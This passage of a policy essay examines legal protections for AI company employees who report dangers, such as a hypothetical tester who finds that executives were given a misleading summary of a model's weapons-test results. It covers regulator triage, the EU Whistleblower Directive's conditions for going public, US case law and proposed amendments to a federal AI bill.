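GAO also found that tax confidentiality law prevents the IRS from confirming to the Labor Department that a person gave it information, even when that person claims to have lost a job for doing so. The IRS has asked Congress to change this in every annual report since 2021. An AI law could avoid the problem by letting a recipient confirm to the agency handling the retaliation case that it received a report, if the reporter agrees.

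The study suggests that reports are worth the effort. The IRS has collected about $7.9 billion with whistleblowers' help since 2007. GAO estimates that whistleblowers have helped the SEC collect between $7.3 billion and $22 billion. The range is wide because the SEC doesn't publish the actual figure, to avoid revealing which cases began with an insider.

### Should the law require an investigation?

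The tester risks a job, and perhaps a career, by sending a report. If the law doesn't require anyone to read it, the tester takes that risk for very little in return. In England's health service, many more staff feel safe raising concerns about clinical safety than expect anyone to address them. An employee of an AI company who likewise expects no response may decide not to report.

A binding duty could help officials too. A Commerce Department official who receives a warning about a model that the White House wants released would find it easier to ask questions if the law required it. A duty also makes reports harder to lose. If a named person at the Food and Drug Administration had been obliged to assess the first complaint about the infant formula factory by a certain date, that person would have had a reason to look for it.

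A duty to investigate would not have led the SEC to catch Madoff, because it did investigate him repeatedly and could have shown a court a file for each inquiry. It needed someone who understood the complaints and a rule against closing the case before checking the trades with a third party. Requiring more investigations from the same staff would probably have made each one shallower.

The Office of Special Counsel's figures show that its staff have met their strict deadline for assessing reports almost every time, while ordering investigations in a shrinking share of cases. If Congress required an AI authority to investigate every report within 30 days, the authority could comply by sending the company a form letter and filing the reply.

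The shortage of experts makes this worse. Even the EU's AI Office, which is well staffed by comparison, has only a few dozen people working on AI safety. A hypothetical office with three specialists, each working 44 weeks a year, has 132 weeks of specialist time. If it receives 200 reports and a proper investigation takes a specialist three weeks, investigating them all would take 600 weeks. If the specialists instead start by spending half a day reading each report, the reading takes 20 weeks and leaves time for about 37 investigations.

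If a fifth of the reports were well founded, roughly the rate for concerns about nuclear reactors, the office would have 40 well-founded reports. It couldn't investigate all 40 even if it never chose an unfounded one, and it will sometimes choose wrongly. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a small office should be legally required to read every report carefully and have some freedom to decide which ones to investigate.

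The office's freedom to decide which reports to investigate needs limits, or the office could investigate none of them. The law could require an investigation whenever a qualified reader finds a credible risk of mass casualties. For any other report, the law could require the office to give a written reason if it closes the case, and to name the person who decided.

### Making triage work

Triage, the first sorting of reports, often falls to junior staff because it looks like clerical work. Kotz's 2009 draft recommendations would have changed that at the SEC by having someone with experience of the subject review any tip before the agency rejected it. He also wanted in-depth interviews with the source of any complaint that looked credible, deadlines for vetting tips, and a record of who had decided what and why.

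The SEC now has an Office of Market Intelligence that examines each tip and sends the good ones to the right division. The money the SEC has recovered since suggests that many useful tips get through. As with the Office of Special Counsel, outsiders can't see which useful tips it misses.

For AI, the reader should consider how bad the harm would be, how soon it could happen, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a quick check would settle the matter. The tester's report ranks high on all of these, because a model whose weights are public or stolen can't be recalled, a weapon could kill thousands, and comparing two documents would show whether the summary was misleading. A report that a company has a careless attitude to safety may be just as important, but it can wait until other reports support or contradict it.

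Recipients can't tell whether a report is true from how persuasive it is. The SEC's staff dismissed the best analysis of Madoff partly because they couldn't follow it. A reader who doesn't understand a report should therefore have to pass it to someone who does, rather than mark it as weak. A second specialist could reread any report of a severe danger before the office closes it. Outside reviewers could check a sample of closed cases every year, as the NRC does with the states.

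With those arrangements in place, an authority that received the tester's report on day two could work like this:

- **Day three:** A specialist reads the report and asks the tester's lawyer which file would settle the question.
- **Day four:** The authority orders the company to preserve its records, hand over the results of several safety tests and state who has seen them. An executive has to sign the answer.
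- **Day seven:** A biologist compares the raw results with the summary and checks some of them against an outside evaluator's records, or repeats part of the test.
- **Day eight:** A named official decides whether to seek a delay and writes down the reasons.

The company could use up the remaining days by contesting the order. In California, the official would still have no clear power to stop a lawful release. But the company's executives would have to decide whether to launch a model while refusing to show the state its results on a weapons test.

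Congress could add the lighter duties to the federal AI bill without creating a new agency. Any federal regulator that received a report of a substantial and specific danger would have to acknowledge it within two days, have a qualified person assess it within five, and, if it took no action, explain why to the person who made the report. It would also have to publish yearly totals. These rules should apply to agencies but not to individual members of Congress, who couldn't realistically meet them. An agency without a qualified person would need an agreement with an agency that had one, and the money to pay for the work.

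A prompt refusal would be useful to the tester too. If the official writes on day seven that the agency has no authority over the model, the tester has three days to try someone else. If the official writes that the biologist has seen the raw results and agrees that they are minor, the tester can learn that the concern may have been wrong without going to a newspaper.

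## When should a report to the public be protected?

Suppose the Attorney General's office replies on day seven that it has no authority over the tester's model. The release is three days away, and the tester thinks about calling a newspaper.

In California, no whistleblower statute expressly protects that call. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't cover public disclosure even when the danger is extreme and imminent. The federal AI bill wouldn't change this, because the U.S. Senate text doesn't list the press as a recipient either. The tester might have a claim under judge-made law, which in many states forbids employers to fire people for reasons that violate a clear public policy. But LawAI warns in its design guide that even lawyers often can't predict whether such a claim will succeed.

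Courts can read lists of recipients strictly. In 2007 two Boeing auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, complained repeatedly to managers about the company's auditing practices, then gave information to a Seattle newspaper. Boeing fired them. They sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and argued that a news story might eventually "cause information to be provided" to Congress or a regulator, which the Act protects. The federal appeals court that covers California rejected the argument. Judge Silverman wrote in *Tides v. The Boeing Co* (2011) that this reading would protect virtually any disclosure to anybody. The AI bill has a similar list of recipients and lacks the phrase the auditors relied on, so an AI employee who went to a newspaper would probably lose too.

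Federal employees have more freedom. Their whistleblower law protects "any disclosure" of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, unless a law or a national security order requires secrecy. Silverman notes that courts have applied it to disclosures to the press. A scientist at the government's AI testing center might therefore have more protection when talking to a newspaper than the tester who ran the original experiment would.

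### Europe's three conditions

Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, 2019) protects people who go public if they meet any one of three conditions.

**Official channels have failed.** The person has reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. Since an authority normally has three months to respond, a tester who reports on day two might not meet this condition until about twelve weeks after the release. It is unclear whether a written refusal on day seven would end the wait early, but a legislature could easily specify that it does.

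**The danger is imminent or manifest.** The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose such a danger to the public interest, for example in an emergency or where the damage could be irreversible. They don't have to report to anyone else first.

**Reporting to an authority would be risky or ineffective.** The person has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation, or would probably achieve little because of the particular circumstances. The Directive's examples include cases where someone may destroy evidence or where the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer. An employee who fears only the company's internal channel doesn't meet this condition, because they could still report to an authority. A general belief that regulators are slow probably isn't enough either.

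All three conditions require a suspected breach of the EU laws that the Directive covers. The definition of a breach is fairly broad. It includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule and breaches that are very likely to happen, but not dangers that no such rule addresses. Koivula and Koch also find it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model.

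If an employee meets one of these conditions, the company can't hold them liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret, as long as they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to expose the breach. Someone who goes public anonymously keeps this protection if the company later identifies them. The Directive doesn't override the rules on classified information, and it requires member states to penalise people who knowingly publish false information.

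National laws may differ from this text. As of April 2026, none fully complied with it, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* (2026).

### What OpenAI tells its European staff

OpenAI describes the three conditions only in the EU appendix to its policy on raising concerns. The main text lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. Two colleagues, one in Dublin and one in San Francisco, could therefore face very different consequences for taking the same story about test results to the same newspaper.

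The appendix is also a slightly unreliable guide to the law. OpenAI writes that public disclosure may be protected after a report "internally and/or to a competent authority", which suggests that telling the company is enough. Under Article 15, the employee must also have told an authority, unless the danger is imminent or manifest, or telling an authority would be unsafe or useless. An employee who followed the appendix could wait three months for the company to respond, go to a journalist and be unprotected because they hadn't told an authority first. OpenAI also doesn't mention that an authority might be colluding with the company.

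### A bus driver who went to the press

The EU's highest court has not yet explained what Article 15 means. In *Himov*, a national court asked it whether employees must report both internally and externally before going public, and what counts as "no appropriate action". According to Abazi, Kafteranis and Kierans in *Handbook on Whistleblowing Jurisprudence*, the EU court considered the request manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information.

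A Danish decision shows how narrow the urgent-danger condition can be. In June 2025 a bus driver pressed the assault alarm during a fight between passengers, and nobody at the company's monitoring centre responded. The driver, who had criticised the alarms before, described the problem in a television news segment and soon lost his job. On 7 May 2026, Denmark's Board of Dismissals ruled that the country's whistleblower law did not protect him. Gheysen, in *Bus driver's statements to the press about defective assault alarms*, gives the main reasons:

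- He had not used an internal or external whistleblower channel first.
- He had no reasonable grounds to believe there was an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. He was not in danger himself when he pressed the alarm, and the board saw no reason to think that an answer would have prevented a stabbing that took place after the passengers got off.
- The company had introduced regular checks of the alarms after the incident.

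The driver was not an ideal test case, because he had earlier warnings, had secretly recorded colleagues and had repeatedly set off alarms when there was no emergency. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in other countries. Even so, the court's reasoning should worry an AI employee, because a company could argue that the tester was in no danger, that building a weapon takes many steps a model can't help with, and that it has since improved its safeguards.

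The last argument deserves little weight when a court judges what an employee believed. A company may fix a problem because the story is about to appear, and the employee may have no way of knowing. Courts should ask what the employee had reason to believe when going public.

### A similar rule for the federal bill

In July 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research and policy group, proposed adding conditions like Europe's to the federal AI bill. Gitau and colleagues, who wrote the proposal, argue that an employee must now use official channels, however badly they work, or lose all protection.

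| | EU Directive, Article 15 | Proposed US amendment |
|---|---|---|
| After a failed report | The report must have gone to an authority, which has three to six months | The report may have gone to the company or an authority, which has "a reasonable period" |
| Urgent danger | An imminent or manifest danger to the public interest | An imminent and serious danger to public safety or health |
| Other channels won't work | An authority would be unsafe or unlikely to deal with the breach | Internal or external reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or hidden evidence |
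| Dangers that break no law | Only if they defeat the purpose of a covered EU law | Apparently yes, because the bill covers substantial and specific dangers |
| Classified information | Secrecy laws still apply | No protection |

The American version suits the tester better because it has no fixed waiting period and doesn't require a breach of the law. But an employee could take "a reasonable period" to mean two days, while a judge could take it to mean two months. Congress could fix this by tying the period to the date of the expected harm.

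The wording about futile channels is too loose. Read literally, it would allow an employee to go public because they expected the company to retaliate, even if a trustworthy regulator was ready to help. A better version would require the employee to reasonably believe that no available channel would work.

The urgent-danger condition also omits national security, though the bill covers it elsewhere. An employee who learned that a foreign government was about to steal a model's weights would have to explain why the theft would endanger public safety or health.

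Excluding classified information is sensible, since one employee can't judge what a leak would reveal to a foreign intelligence service. But it leaves a gap in protection for people who work on military models, because a company or agency may classify the results that show the danger. These employees would need the secure routes to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees.

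Gitau and colleagues say that protecting employees who go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. That may be true for employees of private companies, but federal employees already have something close to this protection. Gitau and colleagues also argue that public disclosure can be an alternative to heavier regulation. This argument may appeal more to a Congress reluctant to regulate, because companies could keep developing models with fewer rules in advance, and insiders could alert the public when something went wrong.

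### Why trade secret law treats the public differently

A regulator that receives too much information can keep it confidential, but information published in a newspaper can't be taken back, and some readers may be competitors or people who want a weapon. LawAI gives both risks as reasons not to protect every disclosure about a frontier model. A company could hire a rival's employees to get the rival's secrets, and publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it.

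This difference helps explain why the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only for confidential reports to officials and lawyers, and for court filings under seal. Law professor Peter Menell's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) explains that officials and lawyers have their own duties to keep secrets, so the government can learn of a crime without the company losing the value of its information. A journalist has no such duty to the company.

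Even giving documents to a lawyer can lead to a lawsuit. In 2016 Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, took boxes of documents from the office and gave them to his lawyer. Unum sued him. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the trade secrets claim because it couldn't tell which documents Loftus had taken or whether he planned to use them for anything else. It ordered him and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court and destroy any copies. Menell thinks the court misread the law, because Congress meant the immunity to spare whistleblowers this kind of lawsuit. Until courts settle the point, the tester would be safer telling a lawyer what the records contain and where they are than handing them over.

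Trade secrets are also a problem for the proposed amendment. The AI bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. If a public warning revealed a trade secret, the company could argue that the act was unlawful and the employee was therefore not protected against dismissal. Congress would need to extend the trade secret immunity to public disclosures that meet the new conditions, at least for facts needed to show the danger, as the EU has already done.

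### When no authority can act

The case for protecting public disclosure is strongest when the danger breaks no law. An employee who reports a crime can reasonably expect the police to have some power to act. But as Sayidali and colleagues point out, many of the most serious AI risks aren't yet illegal. If the law protects employees only when they report to officials, it may leave them free to warn only people who can't intervene.

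The European Court of Human Rights accepted a version of this argument in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist confidential documents about the tax arrangements of multinational companies. Luxembourg's courts convicted and fined him. The Court found that this violated his freedom of expression. Because his employer had done nothing illegal, the Court accepted his decision to go to the media.

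The Court weighs six factors, which its guide lists: the channel used, whether the information is authentic, good faith, the public interest in the information, the harm caused, and the severity of the punishment. Abazi and colleagues note that the EU Directive doesn't weigh harm to the employer in the same way. The Court's approach can therefore help an employee who reveals a danger that breaks no law, but the result is harder to predict. Publishing instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards would weigh heavily against the employee. The decision doesn't protect the tester in California, because the Court's rulings don't bind the United States.

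Publicity can prompt people to act even when they have no legal duty to do so. Customers can ask questions, directors can demand the raw results, and legislators can change the law. Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic, for example, helped bring senators together on an AI bill. For the tester, though, a bill would come too late, and a newspaper story could stop the release only by persuading the company to stop it.

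### What could go wrong

The tester might be mistaken. An official can close the file on a weak report, but a false news story about a biological weapon can frighten people and damage a company long after the newspaper corrects it. Requiring reasonable grounds excludes reckless claims but not honest mistakes about difficult experiments. The risk of such mistakes is a good reason to prefer a confidential report when there is time to make one. It is a weaker reason when the company could disprove the story by showing its results to an independent expert.

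Another objection is that elected legislators, not employees, should decide which dangers to allow. But a company can still go ahead with a release after an employee warns the public, and the warning gives voters and legislators information they may have lacked when they left the danger legal.

Companies might also respond by showing test results to fewer people. This would be a serious drawback, because fewer employees could then notice a misleading summary. Strict conditions should limit this response by making protected leaks rare. A company that already distrusts its staff may restrict access anyway.

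The objection that a public report could spread harmful knowledge is harder to answer. Would-be attackers can learn from even a short warning that a particular model is worth trying. Outsiders can't use the model before its release, so they can do little with the warning then, but after the release it could lead them straight to the model. A rule that makes employees wait until official channels have failed can therefore make the eventual disclosure more dangerous by delaying it until after the release.

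### Warning without giving the method

An employee can often disclose that a risk exists without explaining how to exploit it. The tester could give the planned release date and say that, in the company's tests, the model gave more help with a biological weapon than executives were told. The tester would not need to reveal the type of weapon, the questions asked, the model's answers or how the team bypassed the safeguards. The finding alone may not be a trade secret, but in California the company could still fire the tester for revealing it.

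A vague warning is easy to deny, so the tester's lawyer could hire an independent biologist, show them the evidence in confidence, and let them say publicly only whether the concern is serious. The lawyer should first check whether this is legal, because the trade secret immunity mentions disclosure to lawyers and officials but not to experts. AIWI's Third Opinion service may be able to introduce a suitable expert.

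Koivula and Koch describe another option, Psst, a digital safe where people can leave encrypted information. Users can ask for legal or media help, or choose to hear back only if someone else has a similar concern. Two testers who independently describe the same misleading summary would be harder to dismiss than one. But a tester who waits for a match could run out of time before the release.

A journalist may also have an effect before publishing anything, because reporters normally ask a company for comment, and that request could prompt an executive to look at the raw results. It would also alert the company to a leak. If no story appears, the tip may not count as public disclosure, which the Directive defines as making information available in the public domain.

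### Day seven

If the tester has a European contract, they have a reasonable case for going public under the urgent-danger condition, because they have tried an authority, the release is three days away, and the possible harm is mass death. They would still need to connect the misleading summary to a suspected breach of the AI Act. Under the proposed American amendment, they would not need to point to a breach, and the official refusal would help show that further reports were futile.

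A reasonable employee could still get several things wrong:

- **How soon the danger will arrive.** The release is imminent, but an attack might be months away. A court might consider only the attack.
- **Whether the damage is irreversible.** A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can withdraw access or add safeguards, which makes the case for going public before the release weaker.
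- **What the test shows.** The team bypassed the safeguards in a laboratory. The public version may be harder to misuse.
- **Whether anyone has acted.** The board may have quietly postponed the release, or an authority may be questioning the company without telling the tester.
- **What the refusal means.** An office that says it lacks authority may know of another office that has it.

The tester can check some of these points in an afternoon by asking whether the launch date has changed, which safeguards the public version will have, and whether the official who refused the report knows of another authority. A dated note of the answers, kept by the lawyer, would help show a court what the tester had reason to believe before calling the newspaper.
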